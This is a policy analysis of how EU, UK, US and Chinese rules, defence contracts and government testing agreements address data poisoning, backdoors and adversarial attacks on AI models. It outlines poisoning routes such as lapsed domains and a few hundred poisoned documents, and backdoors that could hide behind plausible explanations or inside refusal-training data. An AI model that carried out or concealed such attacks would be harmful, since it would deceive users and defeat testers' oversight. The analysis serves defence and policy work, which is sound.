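The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The July amendments did not change this exclusion. It depends on the system's purpose and not on who makes it, so the Act still covers a defence contractor's civilian products.

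| Case | Does Article 15 apply once it takes effect? |
|---|---|
| A company sells one face-recognition system to both police and an army | Yes, because the police use is high-risk and the system is not exclusively military |
| The company fine-tunes a separate version for the army alone | Not to that version |
| A company sells a vehicle detector to both a relief agency and an army | Probably not, because counting vehicles is not a listed high-risk use |
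| The relief agency uses the detector to decide where to send rescuers first | Probably, because setting priorities for emergency services is a listed use |

An army that buys the same system as the police benefits from protections the provider had to build for civilian customers. But if engineers fine-tune the system on poisoned military images, the Act does not require anyone to look for the fault. A provider could also leave out a protection that slowed the military version down. The gap is wider for the vehicle detector, since Article 15 may not give even its civilian users a right to a robust model. Governments have to cover purely military versions through their own purchasing rules.

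### The largest models and connected products

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, regardless of how customers use them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the computers that hold it.

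These duties don't mention data poisoning or adversarial examples by name. Adversarial testing can include altered inputs, but it also covers attempts to get dangerous help from a chatbot. Securing the computers makes it harder for an intruder to steal or edit the parameters, but it doesn't protect against 250 poisoned web pages that the developer collected itself.

Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for the summary includes the web domains that supplied the most text. Outsiders could use this list to check whether a developer had collected data from a compromised site, but a poisoner could also use it to choose a target. Comiter described this conflict between openness and security.

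Enforcement of these rules starts on 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential*. The EU expects to be able to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity itself in 2027. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply, but the July regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, covers hardware and software products. It takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, but its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes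 available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

If someone used a painted trigger to fool a security camera, the manufacturer would probably have to report it. The duty is less clear if the manufacturer finds poisoned pictures in its training data but no sign that anyone has used the trigger. Yet a warning would be most useful then, because other developers could still check their own data.

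The law also generally does not cover volunteers who maintain a free dataset, models available only through a website, or products made exclusively for defence. Several draft standards for the law require a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components. This list would help a manufacturer trace a faulty code library, but it need not include the data used to build a model.

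A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if the manufacturer demonstrates the required level of protection in the declaration of conformity.

### Rules and guidance elsewhere

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based its standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on protecting AI data. The US agency NIST publishes the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues. China has regulated the training data of public generative AI services since 2023.

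| Document | Binding? | What developers should do about data poisoning | What they should do about adversarial examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK code | No | Secure the supply chain and record where data came from | Assess the threat and test before release | Nobody, unless a customer does |
| ETSI standard | No | Much the same as the UK code | Much the same as the UK code | Nobody by default; ETSI is writing an assessment method |
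| NIST taxonomy | No | Nothing required; it describes attacks and defences | Nothing required; it describes attacks and defences | Nobody |
| Joint guidance | No | Check sources, hashes and digital signatures | Little, since it concentrates on data | Nobody |
| China's rules | Yes, for services offered to the public | Use lawful sources and check samples, mainly for banned content | No specific duty in the training-data rules | Regulators, before launch for many services |

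The UK's AI cyber security code is voluntary, but Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* explains that a business that chooses to follow it must meet every provision marked as required. One of the most useful of these provisions covers public training data. Because developers may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, the code calls for them to record where they got the data, including the address and time of collection for web pages. A developer could then compare these records with a list of 1,000 replaced pictures and learn within minutes whether it had downloaded any.

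The ETSI standard covers deep neural networks, including generative AI, from design to retirement, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that Britain plans to update its code to match. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards for the AI Act, so following ETSI's standard gives a company no legal presumption that it complies with Article 15.

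The joint guidance is the most specific about how poisoned data enters training sets. It discusses the lapsed-domain and Wikipedia-snapshot attacks that Carlini's team described, and recommends cryptographic hashes to detect altered files. It also advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known problems, an honest supplier can sign it without having found a hidden backdoor.

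China's rules are binding but serve a different purpose. Providers must use lawful data sources and improve the accuracy and diversity of their data. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical document for these assessments, providers are to inspect by hand at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable. The rules don't cover organisations that don't offer a service to the public, such as military laboratories.

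Sampling on this scale can detect a source full of banned material but not a small poisoning attack. If 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, a sample of 4,000 would on average contain

4,000 × 250 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01

poisoned documents. An inspector would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one. The inspector would also have to recognise it, and the sample could contain up to 160 unacceptable items and still pass.

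### Should rules cover the work or the result?

A regulator can tell developers what work to do, such as keeping records and running tests, or set a result that the finished model must achieve. Setting a result has the advantage of leaving the method to the developer. But no current test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so nobody can measure the result that matters for data poisoning.

Ordinary statistics show the difficulty. Suppose a vehicle detector labels 10,000 random test photographs without a single mistake. The highest error rate, p, that is still reasonably compatible with this record is given by

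(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which makes p about 0.0003. An inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the detector errs on fewer than 0.03% of similar photographs. But if none of the 10,000 pictures contained the trigger, this figure does not apply to pictures that do, and those are the ones an attacker would use.

Result-based rules are more practical for adversarial examples. A regulator could require a minimum accuracy against a named attack that changes each pixel by no more than a stated amount, or a certificate that small changes to an input will not change the model's output. Developers might then prepare for the named attack and neglect others, and adding new attacks to an official standard can take years. Such rules would work best for narrow tasks, with a new team of attackers for each assessment.

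The main argument for regulating developers' protective work is that inspectors can check whether a developer recorded its sources, tested against attackers who knew the defence, and prepared a replacement model. These steps also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This approach is also fairer, because a company can show that it did its best instead of being punished for a backdoor that nobody knew how to find.

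Critics can fairly object that this approach rewards paperwork. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no checks, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A superficial test could earn the same "yes" as a demanding one. Small companies may also spend money on documents instead of better defences.

In September 2013, the US retailer Target passed its assessment under the payment card rules that inspired Comiter. Within three months, thieves had stolen details of about 40 million cards from its systems. The rules may have prevented other thefts, but passing the assessment was poor evidence that Target was safe.

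Regulators could reduce the problem by testing whether the work produces anything useful. An inspector could name a dataset and time how long the developer took to list every model trained on it, which would test the kind of map Comiter proposed. An inspector could also add harmless, secretly marked items to a copy of the developer's data supply. If 50 out of 200 reached the training set, the filters would have stopped 75% of them, and the developer would have to improve that figure rather than rewrite its policy. The draft European standard already has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning, and a requirement like this could be added there.

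But inspectors could plant only the kinds of poison they knew about. A developer might catch all the planted gibberish and still let through the ordinary-looking technical notes that taught Hu's agents to run an attacker's program.

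## Contracts, testing agreements and joint research with AI companies

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems made only for armed forces, and much of the guidance on AI security is voluntary. Governments can still bargain with the companies that build AI models. They can make security a condition of purchase, offer their testers' expertise in return for early access to models, or share research and intelligence that companies can't get elsewhere.

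### What the Pentagon can demand as a customer

A government that buys AI can ask the supplier for records, tests and a say over later changes. The US Congress told the Pentagon how to use this power in two sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists threats that the policy must address, including tampering with models, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. It does not name data poisoning. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August on gaps in its defences and on the risks of the AI software it uses, authorised or not.

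Section 1513 deals with suppliers and is more explicit. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework that covers "data poisoning risks" in the supply chain and "adversarial tampering" with AI systems. The Pentagon must then require companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under its contracts to follow the framework. The requirements cover training data and parameters as well as code, so they clearly apply to a poisoned dataset. They may not apply to a printed adversarial pattern, which does not alter the system.

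According to Mondaq, the framework will also become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for assessing contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data. That scheme suits rules against stealing or editing a model better than rules about poisoned web pages that a contractor downloads itself.

Congress left the Pentagon room to impose few requirements. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress report but not for finishing the framework, and the Pentagon must weigh new requirements against how much they would slow AI development. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee for fiscal year 2027 would add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and also contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

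Neither section sets a specific standard for decision-support systems such as Maven. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons did not cover them either when IAPS reviewed it, and President Trump's June 2026 order to update that directive did not mention them. IAPS proposes Pentagon-wide purchasing standards that would require such systems to resist manipulation and reliably follow their commanders' intent. Suppliers might also have to provide a readable record of the model's reasoning and declare what they can't explain about it. Such a record might have shown commanders that the claim about the Chinese cargo ship came from a chatbot. It would help less against a backdoor, because a model that has learned to call marked trucks "buildings" could also learn to give plausible reasons for the label.

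### Four terms for a contract

A purchaser could put the most useful protections into four contract terms. The wording and time limits here are illustrative.

| Term | Sample wording | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | The supplier will record the source, collection date and hash of all training data. Within five working days of a request, it will list every delivered model that used a named dataset. | A supplier that fine-tuned another company's model may not have that company's records. |
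| Adversarial testing | Before delivery, a team independent of the developers, with full knowledge of the defences, will attack the model and search for backdoors. The supplier will hand over the attacks as well as the results. | The team may never try the right trigger. |
| Notice of compromise | The supplier will notify the customer within 72 hours of finding credible evidence that someone has corrupted a delivered model or its data, even if no harm has occurred. | The supplier may be slow to accept that the evidence is credible. |
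| Right to retest | The supplier will announce updates 14 days ahead, keep the old version available and let the customer repeat its tests. In an emergency, it may return to an approved version at once. | Testing takes staff and delays useful updates. |

Handing over the attacks matters because the customer can then run the same ones on each new version. Suppose the old version of a vehicle detector fails 40 of 400 stored attacks and the new version fails 60. The update has fixed 15 of the old failures and introduced 35 new ones. If the update had made no real difference, the two groups would be about equal, with a typical gap of

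√(15 + 35) ≈ 7

The actual gap is 20, nearly three times as large, so the update has probably made the detector weaker. The customer should also add new attacks each time, because the supplier may otherwise train the model to pass the stored ones.

US policy already points towards control over updates. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would make it harder for a supplier to pass on a backdoor in an unannounced update. If applied rigidly, it would also delay repairs. A supplier that discovers a backdoor should be able to switch to a clean version before getting official approval, so the sample term allows for emergencies.

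Contracts work best when the customer matters to the supplier. A firm that builds vehicle detectors for armies will probably accept all four terms. A company that sells one chatbot to millions of customers may refuse to open its training records for a single buyer, or charge a great deal for it. The customer also needs staff who can judge what it receives. Cancelling the contract after an attack does not fix a model that troops are already using.

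### Early access for government testers

In a testing agreement, a company lets officials examine a model before release. The government contributes specialists and secret knowledge of threats, and the company learns about problems while it can still fix them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none so that testers can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The UK AI Security Institute has similar voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test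 latest AI models, minister says*.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a separate route for government access to models through the US security agencies on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

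Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials had completed the framework in August. They had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Lawfare points out that the order moved this work towards the security agencies and away from the civilian standards office that had run most federal testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA would both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outsider to catch its mistakes. It suggests using government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but adding them would use up some of the time in a short review.

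### Whether the tests look for poisoning

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a private version of such testing, in which four outside organisations will examine its models from within the company. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see training data, source code and unfinished models. This access is more useful for detecting data poisoning than what any of the government arrangements publicly promise, but OpenAI wants the evaluators mainly to study whether its models follow their developers' intentions.

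| Arrangement | Main subject of the tests | Data poisoning and adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Abilities and risks that affect national security | Neither appears in the May 2026 announcement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Abilities, risks and the strength of safeguards | Testing safeguards probably involves hostile prompts; officials have not described routine checks for poisoning |
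| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Neither appears in the order |
| OpenAI's private evaluators | Hidden misbehaviour and OpenAI's ability to notice it | Evaluators could look for poison, but it is not a stated task |

The government tests seem to deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, such as whether a malicious user could get help with a cyberattack. A model could pass these tests and still fail a test for poisoning, which would have to check whether somebody has already changed the answers that an honest user gets.

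If an attacker planted a backdoor in the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the version without safeguards that testers receive might not contain it. To find backdoors, testers would need the version that customers will use, along with its data records.

Classified tests may go further than the public descriptions suggest, but outsiders have less and less information to judge by. The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

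Voluntary access can also end. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to wait for an American review. Washington reversed its position in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister then confirmed that the institute was testing new models, including one from Google, but told reporters that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last.

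A broader promise of outside checks is no firmer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which calls for internal controls, audits and independent evaluation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points to the wording, in which the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt these measures. The article's author used to negotiate security agreements with foreign investors for the US government, and by law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord would not meet the requirements to be verifiable and enforceable. OpenAI did, however, cite the Accord when it brought in the four evaluators.

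### Joint research and threat intelligence

Companies have the models and computing power to study poisoning at a realistic scale, and governments have secret information about who might attempt it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, worked with Anthropic on the experiments with 250 poisoned documents and published the results for every developer to use. CAISSI's first benchmark with the company Scale AI instead uses 600 questions to measure how far models help people with potentially dangerous chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

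The June memorandum gave US security agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, partly through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partners may share threat intelligence, attack models in joint exercises, vet staff and carry out security research that companies can't do alone. The White House names only one threat in this passage, the copying of American models by training other models on their answers. The partnerships could also cover poisoning, and the memorandum elsewhere lists adversarial attacks among the incidents agencies must prepare for.

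Secrecy makes threat intelligence hard to use. An agency might learn that a foreign service has bought 50 lapsed web domains to poison an image collection. It can tell an AI company's engineer who has a security clearance, but that engineer can't explain the threat to colleagues who don't, and they may run the software that collects the data. The agency could instead give the company an unclassified list of domains to exclude, without explaining why. That would protect its source, but the company would have to trust the list and might lose some good data. The planned AI-ISAC could pass the list to other companies.

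Bug bounties bring in researchers who work for neither the government nor the AI company. In Hack the Pentagon, a 2016 trial on the Defense Department's public websites, outsiders found 138 valid flaws and earned about $75,000. The Pentagon could offer similar bounties for attacks on a vehicle detector, paying for repeatable attacks that work on images the researcher has not seen rather than for single mistakes. It could also plant several backdoors in test copies of a model and reward whoever found the most with the fewest false alarms. It could not give the public a secret model, but it could offer the commercial model that the secret one was built from, since the two may share weaknesses.

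### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Negotiations over military use of Anthropic's Claude models broke down in February 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Tom's Hardware explains that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the dispute was still in the courts in August, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration.

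The Pentagon argued that elected officials and commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. It also had a practical worry that a company could cut off software in the middle of an operation. According to a Fudan University review, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, linked the dispute to NSPM-11's ban on outside interference. The Pentagon's position has some merit on security grounds, because an intruder who broke into the supplier could misuse any remote off-switch.

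Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved, and that the law had not kept up with AI's power to analyse personal data. The argument about reliability is stronger when an enemy is trying to deceive the model. Restricting how a model is used contains the damage from an undiscovered backdoor, much as running an agent in an isolated environment contains the damage it can do. But a supplier's limits can't replace the armed forces' own rules, since another supplier may offer the same service without those limits. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

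The label had drawbacks for security, whichever side had the better argument. A supply-chain risk warning is most useful when buyers can take it to mean that an enemy may have tampered with a product. If a government also issues one in a dispute over contract terms, buyers learn less from the next warning. The Pentagon also had to move Maven to other models, each with its own training data and weaknesses, and start testing again.

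NSPM-11 goes further and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. A supplier that fears losing its contract may not report a flaw, so the notice term should state that a prompt, honest report will never count against the company.

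### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) reports that the action barred foreigners from using Fable, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

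The government had a serious concern that a hostile state could use a model like Mythos to break into American networks. An earlier version of Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a full launch. The think tank objects to secret, unchecked power. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with public reasons and court review. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules "a strained fit" and notes that in May 2025 the administration itself cancelled the rule that would have put model parameters on the control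 list. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic agreed governments should be able to block unsafe releases, and cites a critic who calls the actual process arbitrary.

The government's two actions against Anthropic show how fast a government can remove a model, though neither was a response to poisoning or adversarial examples. Such speed might be necessary if someone found a dangerous backdoor in a popular model. Export controls would be a poor tool for that, because they restrict foreigners, while a backdoor endangers users everywhere. It would be better to let officials order a warning to all customers and suspend only the affected version, so that hospitals and armed forces could switch to a version they had already tested.

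### Trade secrets, foreign customers and spies

Developers guard the mix of data used to train a model as closely as the model itself. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the federal framework to face probing questions about training data and test results. It warns that storing such details on government computers would also create a target for spies. A government can avoid collecting much of this information when checking for known poisoned data. For example, it could send the hashes of 1,000 poisoned pictures to the developer, which would search its own records and report only the matches. The government would never see the dataset, though it would still have to trust the developer's answer.

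Companies that sell to several countries face competing demands. For example, the NSA might ask a developer to fix a backdoor only in the American version of a model, even though the developer has promised British hospitals prompt notice of any compromise. Conner notes that outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished US framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Allies could reduce the problem by agreeing that any report of a confirmed backdoor in a shared model goes to all of them at the same time.

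The NSA's role is also awkward because it helps protect American systems but breaks into foreign ones, and the executive order gives it early access to models that foreigners will use. Agencies would probe these models for defensive and offensive uses, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, includes one expert's prediction that the United States will gain an offensive advantage. The order allows limits on how the government uses the models it receives. A company could ask an agency to promise that testers will report every weakness they find to the company, and that no one will use the access to plan attacks on its customers. The agency might refuse, and if it agreed, the company could hardly check whether it kept the promise.

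Employees may object to all of this work, as Google's did in 2018. An engineer who won't work on targeting may be glad to help protect a public dataset. Companies would keep more such engineers if they ran defensive research under separate agreements and published the results. This separation would be hard to sustain if the agency that signed those agreements also used the findings for attacks.

### Developers without a contract

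Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, may have no agreement with any government. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI, but Section 1513 binds only companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. If a contractor builds a vehicle detector on a downloaded model, the model's developer owes the Pentagon no records or warning. The purchaser can make the contractor responsible for the whole product, including downloaded parts. The contractor would then have to test the model itself or choose one with better records. Governments could also pay open-weight developers to keep provenance records, which would help civilian users too.

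SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has published proposals that apply beyond government suppliers. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) draws on discussions with more than 200 experts and recommends "responsible innovation". Under this approach, developers would routinely look for harm their work could cause, including outside its intended use, and act to reduce it.

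They found that such practices were spreading unevenly. Small and medium-sized companies commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority, and felt much less equipped than the large developers to handle them. The large developers were inconsistent too, and some disclosed more than others about how they assess risk.

Boulanin and colleagues want universities to teach these practices and to discuss the social effects of research in peer review. They ask large companies to explain their methods and give outside evaluators safer working conditions. Governments would build national testing facilities and help small companies, while international organisations would help countries pool testing resources. Boulanin and colleagues are mainly concerned with the misuse of civilian AI, so their proposals would need additions to cover attacks on the models themselves. For instance, a national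 facility could let a start-up test a downloaded model for known backdoors before selling a product built on it.

Boulanin and colleagues don't expect voluntary practice to be enough, because a company that spends months checking its data may lose customers to one that doesn't. They want governments to set minimum standards together. Government purchasing could help even without a new law. If several allied governments demanded the same provenance records, a small supplier could prepare them once and offer them to every customer, military or civilian.
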